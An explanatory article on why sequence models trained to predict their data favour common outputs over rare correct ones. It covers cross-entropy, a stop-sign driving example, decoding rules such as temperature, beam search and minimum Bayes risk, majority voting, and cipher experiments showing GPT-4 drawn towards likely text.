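# Why sequence models favour common outputs over rare correct ones, and how estimating correctness differs

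## What a sequence model is trained to estimate

A sequence model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a series and assigns a probability to each item that could come next. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the items are pieces of text. In driving software, they can be vehicle movements. Engineers train the model on a very large number of recorded series, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the recordings. The model can then generate a new series by repeatedly picking a likely next item, adding it to the series and predicting again.

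People who use a trained sequence model usually want the right answer to a sum, or a car that obeys the traffic code, rather than a likely continuation. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model doing arithmetic as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems", and argues that the model's original purpose still affects how it performs the later task. The likely output is often also the right one, and the training objective is the first place to look for why it sometimes isn't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the objective is the one aspect of these systems that people define explicitly, while the resulting behaviour is much harder to interpret.

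### Tokens and the probability of a whole output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 44% to "all" as the next token, 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". If the program picks "all", it adds that token to the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

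The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps. Write x for the input and y for an output made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_K. Then

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(y_K|x, y₁, …, y_K₋₁)

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) defines a language model's likelihood by this factorisation. The factorisation is exact, because any probability distribution over sequences can be factorised this way. If a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* gives 0.9 to "Charles" and then 0.95 to "Darwin", the output "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. "It was Darwin" is a different string with its own probability, although any reader would count it as the same answer.

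The formula also applies to outputs other than words. For a driving model, x can be the recent camera images and the car's speed, and y can be a sequence of small changes in steering and braking. Driving models can also learn from recordings instead of written rules. According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that Tesla's FSD V12, a driver-assistance system, has no line of code for stopping at a stop sign and learns from videos of Tesla cars on the road.

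### The loss, and where it is lowest

The usual measure of how badly a model's predictions fit the recordings is the cross-entropy loss. It is the average, over all recorded tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum being averaged, one given 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one given 0.005 adds 5.30 nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average.

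What would the best possible model look like? Fix one input x and suppose that it occurs N times in the data, with the output y following it N(y) times. Call the share f(y) = N(y)/N, and let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The average loss on that input is

L(q) = −Σ f(y) ln q(y)

with the sum running over all possible outputs. The probabilities q(y) have to add up to 1, so the model cannot raise all of them at once. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for minimising under a constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives −f(y)/q(y) + λ = 0, hence q(y) = f(y)/λ. Since the shares and the probabilities both add up to 1, λ must be 1, and q(y) = f(y). The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies of its data.

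A different way of writing the loss makes it plain why no other model can do better. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) splits cross-entropy into a constant and a distance:

L(q) = H(f) + D(f‖q)

Here H(f) is the entropy of the data, −Σ f(y) ln f(y), which depends only on how varied the recorded outputs are. D(f‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution q is from the data's distribution f. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

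For text, then, the ideal prediction for a next token is the number of times the context occurs followed by that token, divided by the number of times the context occurs. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how close trained models come to that ratio, using the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have publicly documented training text. A random sample of contexts would have consisted almost entirely of strings that occur only once, so Izzo drew equal numbers from bins of different frequency and length. On 20% of this sample the match was almost perfect, with a gap of at most 0.0056 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Larger models generally matched the ratio more closely.

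The results for the other 80% are more mixed. Many of the worst misfits were contexts that occur once or twice, with a single recorded continuation. The models spread their probability over other plausible continuations, which seems sensible with only one example. More surprisingly, the misfits also included contexts that occur at least 10,000 times and have many different continuations. Among frequent contexts, the more varied the recorded continuations, the worse the 12-billion-parameter model fitted them (a rank correlation of 0.81). So the frequency result describes the target of training, which real models reach only in some contexts. The Pythia models are also small beside current systems, and the two largest had incorrectly specified initial parameters.

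The model's errors may not fall evenly on common and rare items. Han and colleagues analyse recommenders built on transformers, the type of neural network inside most language models, and derive that early in training a token's internal representation improves at a speed proportional to the token's frequency. Engineers typically stop training when the average loss stops falling, and rare tokens hardly affect that average, so training can end with those tokens still poorly fitted. The argument is theoretical and relies on simplifying assumptions. If it holds for other sequence models, incomplete training makes them favour common outputs more than the frequencies alone would.

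### Correctness as a separate quantity

The derivation doesn't depend on whether y is right for x, because the share f(y) is based only on counts. Researchers often call the recorded next token the "ground truth", which obscures this a little. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) uses the term this way and states that the dataset determines the ground-truth token. When the cross-entropy objective is rewritten as a reward, a token gets credit only if it matches the recorded one, so matching a recorded mistake earns credit on the same terms as matching a recorded fact.

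Judging whether an output is correct requires a standard from outside the recordings, such as arithmetic, a birth certificate or the traffic code. The correctness estimate, written p(correct|x,y), is the probability that output y is right for input x by that standard. The output probabilities p(y|x) must add up to 1 over all outputs for one input, so one can rise only if others fall. Correctness estimates don't have this constraint. Ten phrasings of the right answer can each have a correctness estimate of 1, and for a question that every source gets wrong, every recorded answer has a correctness of 0.

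Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the same distinction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They divide plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and define a separate yes/no problem, "Is-It-Valid", whose training examples are labelled plus or minus. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" gets a plus and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" a minus. Ordinary text has no such labels. Their proofs assume that all the training text is valid, yet they find that a model fitted to it will still produce errors. They add that real corpora also contain many factual mistakes, which a model can copy.

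Crossing frequency with correctness gives four cases.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Language: "Charles Darwin" as the author of *The Origin of Species*. Driving: stopping at a red light. | Language: "ten per cent" as the share of the brain that people use, wherever repetitions of the myth outnumber corrections. Driving: rolling slowly through a stop sign. |
| **Rare** | Language: "virtually all of it", in answer to the same question about the brain. Driving: coming to a full stop at the stop sign. | Language: "Greatings" for "Greetings". Driving: entering a one-way street from the wrong end. |

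A model that matches frequencies does well on the Darwin and red-light examples, and it seldom produces "Greatings" or drives the wrong way up a one-way street. It fails only on the brain-myth and stop-sign examples, where the same training that suppresses misspellings also suppresses the right output.

"Rare" here means that an output makes up a small share of the training examples for a given input. A little-known person's birthday that appears in a single obituary is rare in a different sense. It makes up 100% of the examples for its input, but the model has only that one example to learn from.

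### A thousand approaches to a stop sign

Suppose a driving model learns from 1,000 recorded approaches to one stop sign, and its input is identical in each. The car comes to a full stop, as the law requires, in 5 of them and rolls through at walking pace in the other 995. (The proportion is based on a remark at a Tesla demonstration that about 0.5% of human drivers stop completely, reported in Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* in August 2023.)

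A model that matches the frequencies gives the full stop a probability of 0.005. Its average loss is 0.005 × 5.30 + 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.031 nats. A model that gives the full stop, the lawful action, a probability of 0.995 predicts 5 records very well and the other 995 very badly. Its average loss is about 5.27 nats, more than 160 times as high.

| Probability of a full stop | Average loss (nats) |
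|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.005 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.995 | 5.27 |

Of the three models with a finite loss, the one that would obey the law has by far the highest. Recording a million approaches with the same proportions would not change this, because the loss would still be lowest for a model that matches the 0.5%.

The model in the first row, which rules out the full stop, has an infinite loss because the full stop occurs in five records and the logarithm of zero is unbounded. Training therefore leaves the rare correct output with a small probability. A program that draws movements at random from the frequency-matching model would stop fully about once in 200 approaches. A program that always takes the most probable movement, the mode, would never stop fully. A setting called temperature can move the program between these two behaviours.

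Now add a correctness estimate. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new information, gives the probability of an output on the condition that it is correct:

p(y|x, correct) = p(correct|x,y) · p(y|x) / p(correct|x)

The full stop has a correctness of 1 and the roll has a correctness of 0. The denominator is the chance that an output drawn from the model is correct, which is 1 × 0.005 + 0 × 0.995 = 0.005. The formula gives the full stop a probability of 1 × 0.005 / 0.005 = 1 and the roll a probability of 0, so the car now stops every time, with the same recordings and the same model.

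Ordinary training supplies only one term on the right-hand side, p(y|x). The term p(correct|x,y), which is also needed to compute the denominator, has to come from another source, such as a person who labels recordings or a program that compares the wheel speed with the traffic code.

If a correctness estimate only reweights the model's probabilities, it must favour the correct output strongly enough to overcome the difference in frequency. Rolls outnumber full stops by 199 to 1, so the full stop passes one half only when its correctness estimate is more than 199 times that of the roll. If the estimates are 0.99 for the full stop and 0.01 for the roll, the products are 0.00495 and 0.00995, which gives the full stop a probability of only about 33%. Reweighting also leaves any output with p(y|x) = 0 at zero, however correct it is. A program could instead ignore the frequencies and take the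 output with the highest correctness estimate. It would then choose the full stop over the roll, but it could also choose a strange manoeuvre that the estimate happens to overrate.

### When frequency is a good guide

The stop sign example is deliberately unfavourable to sequence models, because almost every record in it shares the same error. Much of what people write and do is not like that. When many sources answer a question and their mistakes differ, no single wrong answer gets much probability, and the right answer is also the most common one. This is a large part of why sequence models are useful.

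There is good evidence for it on factual and mathematical questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew many answers per question from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, grouped answers with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They compared confidence with accuracy on four sets of questions. Base models, which are trained only to predict their data, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, so when the largest group held about 70% of the answers, it was right about 70% of the time. The proposed explanation is that training should already have corrected simple errors in confidence, because correcting them lowers the loss. For example, if a model were 70% confident but 60% right on some recognisable kind of question, a simple downward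 adjustment would lower its loss.

That argument assumes that the answers in the data are right. *Know When You're Wrong* states the same condition, that the training data must represent the true task. At the stop sign, "99.5% roll" is a perfectly calibrated forecast of what drivers do, but it is almost completely wrong as a measure of confidence that rolling is lawful.

Training on prediction can even lead a model to represent truth internally. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a toy corpus in which a share ρ of passages is truthful and gives the answer set by a fixed rule, while the rest give a random answer from a list. With ρ = 0.8 and a list of 100 answers, the best predictor that has no information about which kind of passage it is reading has a loss of about 1.41 nats per answer. With that information, and with the rule memorised, the loss drops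 to about 0.92, so training favours representing whether a passage is truthful. But the lower loss comes from predicting each kind of passage as it is, which for untruthful passages means spreading probability over answers that are nearly all wrong, so a model may hold information about truth and still output the frequencies.

Few people use a base model directly. Developers usually continue with instruction tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as further training on instructions and questions paired with appropriate responses. This stage commonly keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the model still moves towards the frequencies of its data, but somebody has selected that data. Reinforcement learning, which often follows, replaces the loss with a score for whole outputs. McCoy and colleagues left this later training out of their analysis because they conjectured that the much longer prediction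 phase does more to shape a model's basic nature. But later training does change the probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration they had measured in base models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

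## How one output is chosen from the probabilities

The stop-sign model gives one probability for a full stop and another for a roll, but the car can only do one of them. Choosing an action from these probabilities is called decoding, and it requires a separate rule. Decoding happens after training and doesn't change the model's parameters, so two programs that use the same model can behave quite differently if their decoding rules differ.

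### Sampling, greedy choice and beam search

The simplest rule is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Over many runs, each output appears at a rate close to its probability. Greedy choice takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same output every time.

Greedy choice can miss the mode, the most probable whole output. Suppose a model gives the first token "The" a probability of 0.6 and "A" a probability of 0.4. "The" has two equally likely continuations, and "A" has only one. Greedy choice starts with "The" and finishes with an output of probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although the output that starts with "A" has a probability of 0.40.

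Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial outputs at each step. With a beam size of 10, the program extends each of ten partial outputs by every possible token, keeps the ten most probable results and repeats until the best one is complete. A beam size of 2 would be enough to find the 0.40 output in the example. The method is still approximate, because a partial output that drops out of the top ten can't return, even if it would have led to a high-probability output.

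Programs that sample often discard unlikely tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the stop-sign example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 discards the full stop before drawing, because the roll alone has a probability of 99.5%.

### Temperature

Temperature, written T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that they add up to 1 again:

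p_T(y|x) = p(y|x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′|x)^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. T = 0.5 squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so an output that was 4 times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most likely output. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. The order of the outputs stays the same at every positive temperature.

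Language models apply the formula to one token at a time, which can give a different result from applying it to whole outputs. In the example above, a temperature near 0 leads to "The" when applied to tokens and to "A" when applied to whole outputs. The results are the same when the choice has only one step, as in the cases below.

Decoding may never produce a rare output, even if the model represents it accurately. The stop-sign model gives a full stop a probability of 0.5%, which exactly matches how often drivers make one. At T = 0.5, that chance falls to about 1 in 40,000, and under greedy choice it is zero, so watching the car might not reveal that the model had learned that some drivers stop. Setting T = 2 raises the chance of a full stop to about 6.6%, but it also makes every other rare manoeuvre more likely, including the dangerous ones.

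Whether a low temperature helps depends on how probability is spread across the wrong answers. If the right answer to a question has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, sampling at T = 0.5 raises the right answer's share to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. If the right answer has 30%, a shared error has 50% and another error has 20%, the same temperature lowers the right answer's share to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04), or about 24%, and raises the shared error's to about 66%.

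| Temperature | Right answer at 40%, scattered errors | Right answer at 30%, shared error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 32% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 11% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two questions start only ten percentage points apart and end at opposite extremes. The formula has no term for correctness, so it raises the probability of whichever output is already most likely.

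### How a model can outperform the people it imitates

The scattered-error column implies that a model can do better than everyone who supplied its data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for an idealised learner and test it on chess. They assume that a group of experts all face the same inputs and are equally likely to supply any given record, and that the learner perfectly matches the frequencies in their combined data. A reward function scores each output for each input. At T = 1, the learner's distribution is the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's.

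Their noisy-expert proposition shows what a lower temperature can add. A single expert gives the correct output with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all possible outputs, the correct one included. However large ε is, short of 1, the correct output stays on top, because the random picks add the same amount to every output. With 20 possible outputs, one of them correct, and ε = 0.9, the correct output has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 and each wrong one has 0.045. This expert is wrong more than 85% of the time, yet a program that always takes the mode is always right. The proposition states that there is some temperature below 1 at which, and below which, sampling earns a higher expected reward than the expert. (The proof uses a slightly different temperature formula, exp(p/T) renormalised, which has the same limit as T approaches 0.)

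The result also holds for specialists, each perfect on one part of the inputs and guessing at random on the rest. The random guesses spread evenly across the possible answers, so the specialist's answer is the most probable one in every part.

For the chess experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on the move text of games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each model's data included only players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received no rules, no view of the board and no player ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three engine strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

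The improvement was concentrated in a small number of positions. For the 1000-limit model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weaker players mostly playing reasonably and losing through occasional blunders. The model's rating rose substantially even though its near-greedy moves matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1.

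Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-limit model failed because a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random slips, although a player rated 1000 does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes them. They measured how varied the moves were in common positions and found the least variety in the 1500-limit data and the most in the 1000-limit data. This agrees with their explanation but doesn't establish it, since there are only three datasets and they differ in skill as well as variety. They also state that removing noise from human play is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

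### When the experts make the same mistake

The theorem works because the noisy expert's errors are spread evenly. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this route "skill denoising" and states its condition as uncorrelated errors. That term is slightly imprecise, because people can make the same error independently. A thousand drivers who have never met can each decide to roll through a stop sign, which makes rolling through the most common choice. The exact requirement is that no wrong output has a larger share than the right one. Research on learning from noisy labels depends on a similar condition.

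Their experiments show how much denoising can improve accuracy when the requirement holds. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional entities. Each expert was right about a set fraction of the facts and had a randomly chosen wrong version of each of the others. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, greedy choice answered more than 80% of the queries correctly, while sampling at T = 1 stayed close to the experts' accuracy. Adding experts helped because it spread the errors over more wrong answers.

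Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share their misconceptions, in which case a majority vote can fail. They propose a different route, "skill selection", which works if people write more about the subjects they understand. Frequencies in text count passages rather than people. Suppose 90 people share a misconception about maritime law and write one passage each, while 10 lawyers write 20 passages each. The correct answer then has 200 passages against 90, and it is the mode even though nine people in ten have it wrong. For two experts a and b, the condition is

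E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on input x and g is the probability that a record with input x comes from that expert. On average, the better expert on an input must also be the one who supplies more of its records.

In the matching experiment, simulated experts had only 1% or 10% of the facts right but wrote mostly about their own areas, and with enough experts the model was almost perfectly accurate. The errors were still random replacements generated separately for each expert, so the experiment tests specialisation, not misconceptions shared by many experts. The stop sign example also lacks the pattern of experts writing mostly about their own areas, because a driver who always stops has no reason to pass through the junction more often than one who never does.

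### Voting over sampled answers

A program can also approach the most common answer by counting. It samples many worked solutions from one model, reads the final answer of each and returns the answer that appears most often. This technique, self-consistency, also adds together different wordings of the same answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits it with significant improvements on several reasoning tasks and traces the theory behind it to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. (Some developers go further and use the majority answer as a training reward.)

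The theorem implies that adding votes makes a majority vote more accurate when each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong. If there are two possible answers and each vote independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among 11 is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. Repeated samples from one model on one question are independent draws, so taking more of them makes the vote more likely to return the model's most common answer, which in the 30/50/20 example is the shared error.

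Polling several different models might seem to avoid this, since their mistakes could differ. How much it helps depends on the correlation between their errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters, each correct with probability p and with an average pairwise correlation of ρ:

Var = (p(1 − p)/N) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

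As N grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if ρ is 0, but never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. The formula implies that N correlated voters carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models judging other systems' outputs. The ten are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five.

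*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly on a legal benchmark, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is inevitable because multiple-choice questions have few wrong options.

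Voting cannot reveal an error when every candidate gives the same wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines eight candidate answers per question on medical benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, all eight candidates agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13.4% to 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 29% of the questions had unanimous answers, and 79.0% of those were wrong. Instructing the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. On the three easier benchmarks, supplying counter-evidence retrieved from documents outside the model overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

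Larger models don't seem to remove the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that has the same meaning as all 15 answers sampled at T = 0.5. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The low temperature inflates the count of self-consistent errors somewhat. A one-token answer with a probability of 80% and a single rival at 20% would appear in all 15 samples about 3.5% of the time at T = 1, but about 40% of the time at T = 0.5. However, every model was sampled at the same temperature, so this can't easily explain why only one kind of error fell. The cause is not settled, but Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the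 training data and biases from supervised training as possibilities.

They also found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also made consistently by a larger model from a different developer. This figure isn't comparable with the 87% from Colombian law, which covers only models that had already failed on a question. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently. A second model can therefore still be a useful check on the first.

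On average, agreement between runs is still evidence that an answer is correct. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran four small diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions, 20 times on each question. Across 1,600 combinations of model and question, the odds that the most common answer was correct rose by a factor of about 1.4 for every ten-percentage-point increase in its share of the runs. In 78 combinations, the answer also settled early within each run but was wrong, and in 77 of these all 20 runs gave the same answer.

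### Why the mode can be a poor output

In all these cases, the mode fails because a wrong answer is more common than the right one. With long outputs, the mode can also be bad when nearly everything the model would generate is good. Machine translation researchers worked this out around 2020.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) present a program that always finds a translation model's most probable output. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so the program can abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability drops below that of the most probable complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, and for 51.8% of them the most probable translation was empty.

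| Decoding | Translation quality (BLEU) | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU measures the overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search scored well largely because it failed to find the mode, the most probable output. In *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, quality peaks at a beam size of 10 and then falls with larger beams as the translations become too short.

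Stahlberg and Byrne took this as a serious failure of the model. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blamed much of the problem on searching for the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for three language pairs, in both directions. The empty translation appeared among the samples for only 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences, depending on the language pair and direction. For those sentences, it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples on average. The samples matched the lengths and word patterns of human translations reasonably well, while beam search outputs deviated from them and were usually too short.

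The most probable output, or mode, can still be rare because a sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7 at every step, its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable, although a program that samples would return it only about once in 1,000 runs. The remaining probability is spread over a huge number of acceptable translations, each unlikely on its own.

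Better training wouldn't necessarily fix this. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) consider a perfectly trained model and data with a little noise. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and some fraction of the records contain one of ten bad outputs instead. The most probable output is still a good translation as long as that fraction is below one third. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, the tolerable fraction falls to about 8 in 10³⁰, so one bad record in a trillion would be far more than enough to make a bad output the most probable. Nearly all of this data is correct, but it is divided among so many good abstracts that each one is rarer than the error.

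Sampling has the opposite weakness. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story contains ten misspellings on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 contains none. The mode contains no misspellings because the correct spelling is the most likely at each position.

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for exact modes in the language model LLaMA-7B. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. In two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were requests for a fact with a single answer. So choosing the mode makes more sense for a date or a name than for an essay.

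### Choosing the output with the best expected score

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the most probable output with the one that has the best expected score. It needs a utility function u(y, h), which scores a candidate output h against a reference y, for example by how many words they share. The rule picks

h* = argmax over h of Σ p(y|x) · u(y, h)

No human reference is involved. The model's own outputs serve as the references, weighted by their probabilities.

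Suppose the empty translation has a probability of 10% and 15 good translations have 6% each. Suppose also that any output scores 1 against itself, two different good translations score 0.7 against each other, and the empty one scores 0 against all the good ones. The empty translation is the mode, but its expected score is 0.10. A good translation's expected score is 0.06 × 1 + 14 × 0.06 × 0.7, or about 0.65, because it is similar to the other 14 good translations.

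Nobody can sum over all possible outputs, so Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples, scored each against all 30 and took the one with the highest average. On test sentences from their language pairs with little training data, this scored 26.0 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, against 24.3 for beam search and 21.8 for a single sample. On English and German, with far more training data, beam search scored higher, at 37.1 against 34.4. They also had a program pick the best of the 30 samples by comparing them with the human translation, which scored 28.9 on the pairs with little data and 38.3 on English and German. Better outputs were already among the samples, but the model's probabilities weren't enough to identify them.

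The utility function determines what counts as similar, and some familiar rules are special cases. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected score of h is p(h|x), so the rule picks the mode. If u is 1 whenever two outputs give the same final answer, the rule becomes a majority vote. With this second utility, the expected scores in the 30/50/20 example are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the rule again picks the shared error.

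The method still depends on the model's probabilities for its references and, in practice, for its candidates. At the stop sign, 30 samples would include a full stop only about 14% of the time. Even then, with an exact-match utility, the full stop's expected score would be 0.005, against 0.995 for rolling. A designer could change the utility so that it subtracts 1,000 points for rolling where the reference stops. Rolling's expected score would drop to 0.995 − 0.005 × 1,000, or about −4, and a full stop would win whenever it was among the candidates. But the penalty works only because the designer has already judged that rolling is the worse mistake. If the utility instead ignored the reference and scored each candidate by whether it is right, the weights p(y|x), which add up to 1, would drop out of the sum and leave only the correctness estimate, p(correct|x,h).

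## The pull of likely text on tasks with one right answer

Some tasks, such as reversing a list of words or decoding a simple cipher, have exactly one right answer, which anyone can work out from the input. That answer is right regardless of how often it appears in ordinary text. But language models make more mistakes on these tasks when the right answer is unusual text, and they often produce more common text instead.

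### How an expectation can outweigh an instruction

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. Their main example is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and that people use in online forums to hide spoilers. It turns "own" into "bja" and "owl" into "bjy". If x is the coded message and y is a possible decoding, then

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

The first factor is the probability that y would give this message when encoded. For a program that applies the cipher perfectly, this probability is 1 for the right decoding and 0 for all others. The second factor, the prior probability, is how likely y is as a piece of text, whatever the message. (McCoy and colleagues call it "output probability", which is easy to confuse with p(y|x).) When the first factor is zero for all decodings but one, the prior can't change the result.

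Neural networks rarely give a probability of exactly zero, though. Suppose the message encodes "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence. If the model decodes the cipher well but imperfectly, the first factor might be 0.99 for "owl" and 0.001 for "own". The first factor then favours "owl" by 990 to 1, the prior favours "own" by 10,000 to 1, and "own" has a probability of about 91%. If the first factor for "own" were 0.00001 instead, "owl" would have a probability of about 91%.

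McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to estimate p(y|x) should behave as if it computed the two factors separately, though they don't claim that it does. If so, the less well a model has learned a computation, the more its answers should look like common text and the less they should depend on the input. GPT-4's attempts at rot-10, a rarely used shift, fit this prediction well. Its answers included a motivational saying often credited to Aristotle and the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be", in response to messages about quite different things. On average, turning a rot-10 answer into the right one took 68.4 single-character edits, compared with 3.4 for rot-13.

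Not all errors favour the more common word. When decoding a rot-2 message, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", a much more common word. This probably happened because the instructions were about ciphers, which made related words more likely.

### Matched sentences of high and low probability

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting and multiplication. They set the temperature to 0, so random sampling didn't cause the wrong answers.

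Several tasks used three sets of 100 sentences. The likely sentences came from an online news service. For the second set, a language model replaced some of their words with others that were grammatical but improbable in context, so "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third and least likely set contained the second set's sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the most and least likely cases. The counting figures are an example from Ku and colleagues, where 30 is the common number and 29 the rare one.

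| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Turning Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |
| Counting the letters in a list | 97% | 17% |

The size of the effect varies a lot. For acronyms it is only nine percentage points, although it is statistically significant. The article-swapping result is harder to interpret, because the input and the answer are nearly the same text, so an unlikely answer always comes with an unlikely input. (Further experiments suggested that the answer was what mattered.)

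In a more targeted test, McCoy and colleagues predicted the particular mistake as well as the drop in accuracy. They replaced one word in each of the likely sentences with a similar-looking word, at most two edits away, that was grammatical but odd. They then asked the models to decode the new sentences from rot-13. Both models gave the ordinary word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed "owl" back to "own", "otters" to "others" and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility".

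### Common tasks and familiar inputs

The models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same kind. GPT-4 decoded likely sentences from a shift cipher with 82% accuracy when the shift was one letter, 76% when it was three and about 50% when it was thirteen. Its accuracy was below 3% at each of the other 22 shifts. It scored 2% at a shift of two, though a person who could decode shifts of one and three would almost certainly be able to decode two. One, three and thirteen are the shifts that appear most often in C4, a large collection of web text.

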